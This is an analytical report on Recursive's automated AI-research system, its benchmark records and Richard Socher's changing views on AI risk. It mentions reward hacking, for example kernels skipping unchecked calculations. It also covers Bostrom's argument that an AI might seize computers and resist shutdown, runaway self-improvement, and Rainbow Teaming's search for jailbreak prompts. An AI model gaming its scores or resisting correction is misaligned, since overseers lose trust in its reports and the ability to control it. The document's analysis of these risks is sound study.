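The previous record belonged to autoresearch@home, a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked on the problem together. Recursive's system started from the same program as Karpathy's and cut the error by a further 2.8%. Its solution reached the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result about 1.3 times as fast as autoresearch@home's best solution did.

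One of the largest gains came from giving the model a better memory for the last few pieces of text. Socher says the system added tables with entries for recent pairs and triples of these pieces, so the model could look up what tends to follow "New York," for example, instead of working it out. There are too many possible pairs for each to have its own entry, so a formula called a hash assigns several pairs to the same entry. The model learns how much weight to give the entry it finds. Hashing word pairs is an old technique in language processing, so if these ideas are novel, as Socher says, the novelty lies in how the system built the technique into this model. Even so, it is a more interesting change than adjusting a few settings.

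Recursive also gave its system a much cruder starting program. The system reduced the program's error from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly below the public project's best. Recursive warns that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the published techniques independently, because its language models may already have learned many of them.

**The NanoGPT speedrun** is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. By May 2025 its contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to about three, and they later got it below 80 seconds. Recursive's system took off another 2.2 seconds. Improving a program that so many people have tuned is hard, but the community had already removed about 97% of the original time. An AWS executive said in Amazon (2026) that Recursive's results "outpaced years of community-driven optimization." This gives the system too much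 credit, because it beat only the latest record, and its models may well have learned from the work behind the earlier ones.

**SOL-ExecBench** is Nvidia's test of kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. Recursive's kernels closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated hardware limit. This may be the most useful of the three results, because faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. Socher says nobody on the team had made a career of writing kernels.

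### Checks against cheating

Automated research is prone to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task properly. For example, a kernel might skip part of a calculation that the test doesn't check. Recursive chose benchmarks on which such tricks are relatively easy to detect, and its system screens results for reward hacking and random variation before counting an improvement. The company also removed minor hacks from autoresearch@home's best solution and averaged that solution's score over ten runs with different random starting points. Socher says the team worked with Nvidia to rule out cheating in the kernels.

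These are sensible precautions, although Recursive decided what to remove from its rival's solution, and Nvidia is one of Recursive's investors. Helpfully, Recursive published artifacts from the runs for others to inspect and build on. Anyone with the right hardware can rerun a winning program to confirm its score, but that won't show how the system found the program or how much human guidance the system had.

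### Does it count as self-improvement?

In his July talk, Socher called improving NanoChat an important milestone but "not actual RSI," using the common abbreviation for recursive self-improvement. By his definition, the AI must recognize its own shortcomings, have full access to everything that makes it work, from its initial training to the software around it, and use that access to build its next version. The June system improved a small, separate language model and kernels that other programs could use.

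People also had a larger part in this kind of research than the word "automated" suggests. Turing Post points out that Karpathy still sets the score, the budget and the initial research program for his autoresearch agent, even though he no longer takes part in each experiment. Recursive's staff likewise chose the three benchmarks, all of which had fixed goals, even if the company's method searches in an open-ended way.

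Other people use the term more loosely. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for his laboratory's recent progress, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). Faridi takes the term to cover any technique by which AI helps improve later versions of itself. By that definition, many AI companies are already doing it, and Recursive's results would count as soon as the company used them to build its next system. Socher's stricter definition is more useful for judging Recursive because it describes what investors paid for.

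A direct test would be to rebuild the research system using its own discoveries, then give the old and new versions the same fresh problems and computing power. If the new version found improvements faster, the system would have made itself better at research.

Such a test would also depend on whether discoveries made on tiny models work on large ones. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 leading models worked by themselves on a variant of the NanoGPT speedrun. Each run used eight powerful GPUs, and some lasted as long as eight days. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research* that contestants in this variant may change only the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training, and that the aim is to find the best method rather than the fastest program. That makes it closer to research than the main contest.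 Prime Intellect is still not strongly convinced that methods found this way would scale up or be used to train real models.

PulseAugur, which publishes machine-written summaries, reports that agents in an earlier experiment of about 10,000 runs beat the human record, mostly by tuning settings and recombining known methods, but needed people to supply new records to keep improving. Recursive's system recombined ideas well, and its tables for recent text suggest it can go somewhat beyond tuning. A single record doesn't show that it could keep improving without new human ideas.

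The speedrun has one advantage as evidence: it lets readers compare an agent's contribution with human progress over time. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, recommends public contests of this kind for that reason. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the record fell from about three minutes to 79.7 seconds. At that average rate, a further 2.8% reduction equals roughly two weeks of the community's progress, though it may equal more if human progress had slowed by June. Socher says the system needed only a short time, so it may have worked faster than the community, but the gain was small.

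### The argument over a runaway process

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion."

Whether that happens depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Suppose the first round of self-improvement brings a gain $g$, and each later round brings $r$ times the gain of the one before. The total after many rounds is

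$$g + gr + gr^2 + \cdots$$

If $r$ is one half, a first gain of 10 points leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If $r$ is greater than one, each round brings a larger gain than the last, and the total grows without limit. Recursive's June results show the gain from only one round on each benchmark, so they can't be used to estimate $r$. In Amazon's announcement, Socher predicted that the advantage "will compound" as the research loops run by themselves, but the company has not yet tested this publicly.

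The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, that METR stressed its uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact figures, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI is helping at all, given how much code it now writes at the leading companies.

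In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) uses METR's findings in an argument for superintelligence by 2030. AI has advanced very quickly in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and he expects similar progress in AI research. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still maintains that models are less productive because they learn poorly on the job, and he rejects the idea that current models can automate all office work.

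Recursive's benchmarks fit his argument well, since they too have answers that a computer can check. The most expensive decisions in AI research are harder to check. A five-minute experiment can show that a change helps a tiny model, but testing whether it helps a leading model may require a long and costly training run, and generating ideas faster doesn't shorten that run.

A doubling in the pace of research also fits either side of the argument, since it could be the start of a runaway process or a large gain that later levels off. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) takes a middle position, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. It holds that a crude form of the process has already begun, because agents help build the practice tasks that train the next models. The process will grow and become more sophisticated, but the resulting AI would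 still have uneven abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor on its own at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Next Web.

### Since June

In May, The Next Web reported that Recursive planned a public launch of a "Level 1" autonomous training system by mid-2026. The company's first goal was an AI with the capabilities of "50,000 doctors," which would automate AI research. "Doctors" presumably means PhDs, since GV gives the figure as "50,000 PhDs." Recursive does not appear to have launched anything called Level 1. The research system from June could be Level 1 under another name, but Amazon described only the three benchmark records in its July 28 announcement.

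In October, *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, stated that Recursive had produced nothing verifiable. That is too harsh, since outsiders can check the June programs. The article's broader point, that no company had yet got a complete self-improvement loop working, is consistent with what Recursive has published.

In July, Recursive agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing power from Amazon's cloud business, about two-thirds of the money it had raised. Socher calls it the smallest such deal that Recursive will sign (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). The remaining $240 million or less would not cover another deal that size, so the company will need new investors or substantial revenue before it can expand.

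## What Socher has said about the dangers of AI, 2018–2026

Socher has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, but his reasons have changed. In his early articles, he treated superintelligence as science fiction. He now runs a company that is trying to build it, and he argues that superintelligence would do more to protect people than to help attackers.

### Bias as the real danger

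In *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn’t Worried About AI taking Over*, Lashinsky (2017) described Socher as unconcerned about an AI takeover but not complacent about the changes AI would bring. Three months later, in January, Socher (2018) called doomsday scenarios "compelling fictions" with no credible research behind them in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task*. He thought they drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. For example, a Google algorithm had labeled Black faces as gorillas, and in one study an AI that reviewed résumés preferred European-American names to African-American ones.

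Socher wanted companies to be open about where their training data came from and who collected it. He wanted researchers to make the inner workings of models clearer, and he imagined a new job, the "AI Monitor," for people who would check a system's inputs and outputs. He also wanted to bring a wider range of people into the field.

A year later Socher wrote *AI isn’t dangerous, but human bias is* for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. The article uses the example of a bank that has made fewer loans to women and minorities. If the bank trains an AI on its past decisions, the AI may rate these applicants as bad risks and keep turning them down. Deleting gender and race from the data may not solve the problem, because a US zip code often indicates a person's race. Socher thought that people had to look for such substitutes, and that a diverse team would be more likely to notice them.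 The bank would also need to keep a separate record of gender and race, because without it nobody could check whether the new system treated the groups differently.

These examples show that bias deserved attention, but they don't help much in judging whether AI could become dangerous in other ways. The lack of research on rogue superintelligence was also weak evidence against that risk, because nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence before one exists.

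### "P(doom) is still 0"

Fear of extinction became a mainstream subject in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, in *Why AI is humanity's mirror*, Socher (2023) repeated the theme of his earlier articles, that AI reflects both human ingenuity and human flaws.

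He discussed extinction at length in early 2024, in Cognitive Revolution's *Amazing Answers*. Neither he nor the host, Nathan Labenz, mentioned the letter or the statement, but Socher's answers are hard to reconcile with either. When asked about "P(doom)," the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, he said it was "still 0." Labenz objected that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. For example, a thousand separate scenarios, each with a one in 100,000 chance, would add up to about 1%. Socher accepted the principle and changed his answer to "a tiny, tiny number."

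One of his reasons was that he thought a language model would never reason its way to killing everyone and filling the world with the letter A. In theory, this could give a model trained to predict the next word perfect accuracy, but Socher found the idea absurd. He also said that nobody was working on AI that sets its own goals, because customers pay for AI that pursues theirs. In his example, a company might spend billions on a conscious machine, ask it to make money and learn that it would rather watch the sunset. He also didn't think intelligence was enough to gain power, since the smartest people don't always run countries.

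Socher wanted a few researchers to study existential risk, but he opposed spending billions of dollars on it. He compared planning for superintelligence to planning to defend against rogue computers in the age of vacuum tubes. Similarly, he said, the experts who built the early internet never foresaw that foreign powers would use it to interfere in elections. That example also supports preparing early, because some of the internet's basic security weaknesses have been very expensive to fix once billions of people depended on it.

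He was more worried about people who misuse AI deliberately, and agreed with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about this danger. He thought governments could reasonably ban experiments that make viruses deadlier. But he doubted that a freely available protein model would be decisive for someone designing a virus, because a laboratory equipped to build one could already make random changes and test the results. This is a fair point about well-equipped laboratories, although a good model could still reduce the number of tests they need.

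### Intelligence as a volume

By 2026 Socher was predicting the technology he had considered too distant to plan for. According to his publisher's description of Socher (2026), *The Eureka Machine*, he expects a superintelligence that improves itself until it reaches theoretical limits, and he expects AI to produce a century's worth of scientific breakthroughs in a decade.

The book describes intelligence as a volume in a many-dimensional space. Socher told Thought Economics that the dimensions include language, vision, movement, social coordination and the ability to think about one's own thinking. He says no single dimension is necessary or sufficient, since a blind person can be intelligent and so can a machine without a body. He therefore doesn't think superintelligence begins at one clear line.

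The picture is more useful as a profile of separate abilities than as a literal volume. If it were literal, a machine without a body would have no intelligence at all, because a box with any side of length zero has no volume. A system could be far better than people at finding flaws in software and still be clumsy with physical objects, so it could become dangerous well before it was superhuman at everything.

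### Would a superintelligence want to harm people?

In 2026, Socher said he saw no reason why more intelligence should bring a greater wish to kill. He added that an intelligent machine would know it needs people to maintain its servers. He also rejected the well-known story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, saying that an AI clever enough to do that would realize nobody was buying them.

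The usual worry about AI doesn't depend on its wishing to kill, though intelligence and such a wish are different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spoke with Socher for a German newspaper in 2023, has argued that almost any goal can give an AI reason to gather resources and resist being turned off. Suppose someone tells an AI to prove a difficult theorem. More computers would help it, and it can't finish if somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to take computers and stop people from interfering, even if it has nothing against them. Similarly, the paperclip machine may understand that nobody wants its product, but its goal is to make paperclips, not to sell them. Its dependence on human technicians would protect people only until robots could do their work.

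This reply shows how an ordinary goal could lead to harm, but it doesn't show that harm is probable. Developers can try to train systems to accept correction, and an AI that pursues its goals within strict limits may never seek much power. But Socher's first premise doesn't establish that developers will succeed.

### The argument from defense

Socher considers people misusing AI a more realistic danger than AI turning on people. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people, which could make dangerous technologies easy to create. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Socher made that mistake in his articles from 2018 and 2019, but he addresses deliberate attacks directly in his newer argument.

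The hardest case Socher considers is an engineered virus. One that killed instantly would not spread, so the attacker would need a virus that quietly infected everyone before becoming deadly. Socher calls such control over biology nearly magical. If it became possible, he argues, the many people who wanted to prevent an attack would have far more resources than the few who wanted to carry one out, and could use the same technology to build a "super vaccine."

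He then generalizes the argument to any system, "whether human or computational." An attack vector is a way of harming a system, such as a computer network or a human body. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. Socher assumes that each system has a fixed number of attack vectors and that AI makes each one increasingly easy to try. Defenders can then have AI attack their own system in every possible way and protect it against the attacks that work. His interviewer says an essay by Socher changed his mind on the subject. In the interviewer's summary, the essay's claim is that several superintelligences would push the net risk of catastrophe toward zero.

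Suppose a company's network has 10,000 attack vectors and AI can test each one for $10. Testing them all would cost $100,000, but closing them all at $5,000 each would cost $50 million. If the company closed 99.9% of them, ten would remain open.

An attacker who tries the vectors in random order needs, on average,

$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}$$

attempts to find an open one, where $N$ is the total number of vectors and $k$ is the number still open. Here that is about 909 attempts, at a cost of roughly $9,100. If the price of a test falls to $1, the attacker's bill falls to about $910, but the defender's total barely changes, from $50.1 million to $50.01 million. Cheaper testing alone therefore helps the attacker more.

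The defender can test everything again at the original price and fix the last ten for another $150,000. Once every vector is closed, the attacker fails, however little the tests cost. Real attackers also often need to exploit several weaknesses in a row, and defenders may catch them partway. Socher's argument works if defenders can list every vector, fix them all cheaply before an attacker strikes, and trust the AI that does the work.

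### How well the conditions hold

A finite list can still be far too long to test. The number of possible 1,000-byte messages, for example, has more than 2,400 digits. A mathematical proof can cover a huge set of inputs without trying each one. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. Claude's proofs are the best evidence for Socher's optimism about software, since they reduce the work of both finding and repairing weaknesses. But each proof covers only the properties that someone has specified, so it can't rule out a kind of attack that nobody thought to include.

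Flaws in a system are much easier to fix before people depend on it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that nobody had yet deployed. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They gave defenders a head start by telling the US government first and withholding their methods, but they expect their own switch to newer standards to last into the first half of 2027, and many organizations have less money and expertise.

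The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, shows how cheap attacks have become. Both OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show whether attackers would beat defenders with equally good AI. A company could run the same attacks on itself, as Socher recommends, but until it has done so and finished its repairs, it is in more danger than before.

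Society's greater resources help only if they reach the places under attack. A criminal can concentrate on one hospital, while the hospital has to protect all its systems and pay for patient care. The defender's AI also needs to be about as good as the attacker's. *The Problem* gives a reason to doubt that rival AIs will always stay close in ability. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. If one superintelligence pulled ahead that quickly, the others might be too weak to restrain it. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so progress in the wider world may well be slower.

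Theft could also erase a lead. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano urges AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets, because China might otherwise steal a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control one. This is a serious problem for Socher's plan, because an AI that looks for every weakness in a country's computers would be extremely dangerous if it had aims of its own. Several superintelligences could check each other, but they might share faults if companies trained them in similar ways.

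The argument is hardest to apply to biology. Nobody can release thousands of viruses into human bodies to see which ones work, so a defender would need very accurate simulations. *The Eureka Machine* covers simulated life-forms accurate below the level of the cell, according to its publisher, and simulating the human body at that level would help. But defenders would still have to test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public, and US regulators authorized it that December. A year later, billions of people had not received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. Clean air and good masks are more promising in one respect, because they protect against many airborne germs before anyone has identified them.

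### What has changed in Socher's view

In 2024, Socher dismissed the idea of a virus that spreads quietly and kills later as not feasible. He remains skeptical, but he now explains how people could defend themselves if someone built one. This improves on his earlier position because critics can now examine specific assumptions.

Socher can also no longer take much comfort from his earlier view that nobody is working on AI that sets its own goals, because Recursive wants AI to identify its own shortcomings and build its successor. Such a system would at least choose its own intermediate goals, even if people still decided its overall purpose.

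Socher still thinks the risk from a rogue AI is low and that technology usually makes life better. Bias was his main concern in 2018, but it doesn't come up in the Thought Economics interview. The immediate harm he discusses there is lost work. He gives the example of illustrators who could once charge a thousand dollars for a picture and now compete with AI, and he says people need social support during such transitions.

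### Jeff Clune and the critics of full autonomy

Jeff Clune, one of Socher's co-founders at Recursive, is much more worried than Socher. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that the technology carries "tremendous risks" and that he has lost sleep over them. He co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* with Bengio and others that called for making AI safety a priority. He also warns that open-ended algorithms, which Recursive favors, pose special risks because they are creative and can surprise their makers.

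Clune gives three reasons for building self-improving AI anyway. He expects its benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to material scarcity, to outweigh the harm. He thinks somebody will inevitably build it, so people who care about safety should take part. And he believes the same methods can make AI safer.

The second reason is weaker than it looks because, even if self-improving AI is inevitable, another well-funded company may bring it sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Clune's presence would have to improve safety enough to make up for the lost time. His first reason depends on a judgment about probabilities that he doesn't quantify, and reasonable people could weigh a cure for Alzheimer's against a small chance of extinction very differently.

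The third reason has more concrete support. One of Clune's examples is Rainbow Teaming, a method that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024 for finding prompts that make a language model misbehave. It keeps a grid of these prompts, sorted by kind of harm and style of attack. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen square of the grid, and another model judges whether the new version works better than the one already there. As the grid fills with varied attacks, developers can train the target model to resist them. This is close to what Socher proposes, but open-ended search doesn't guarantee a complete list.

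Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety work as its AI becomes more powerful. His essay doesn't specify a test result that would make the company stop.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks nobody should build fully autonomous self-improvement. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity." He worries that as AI takes over more of the research, each new version arrives sooner and people have less time to notice problems. Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision.

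John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is more measured. He told Fortune that earlier models have helped write their successors' code for years, and that attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems have brought minor gains but no great creative leaps. That record is reassuring about research that people still direct, but less so about Recursive, which Socher says will need "much, much less human intervention than any other lab." With fewer people involved, the company would have to rely more on AI to check AI, and nobody yet knows how to make sure the AI doing the checking can be trusted.
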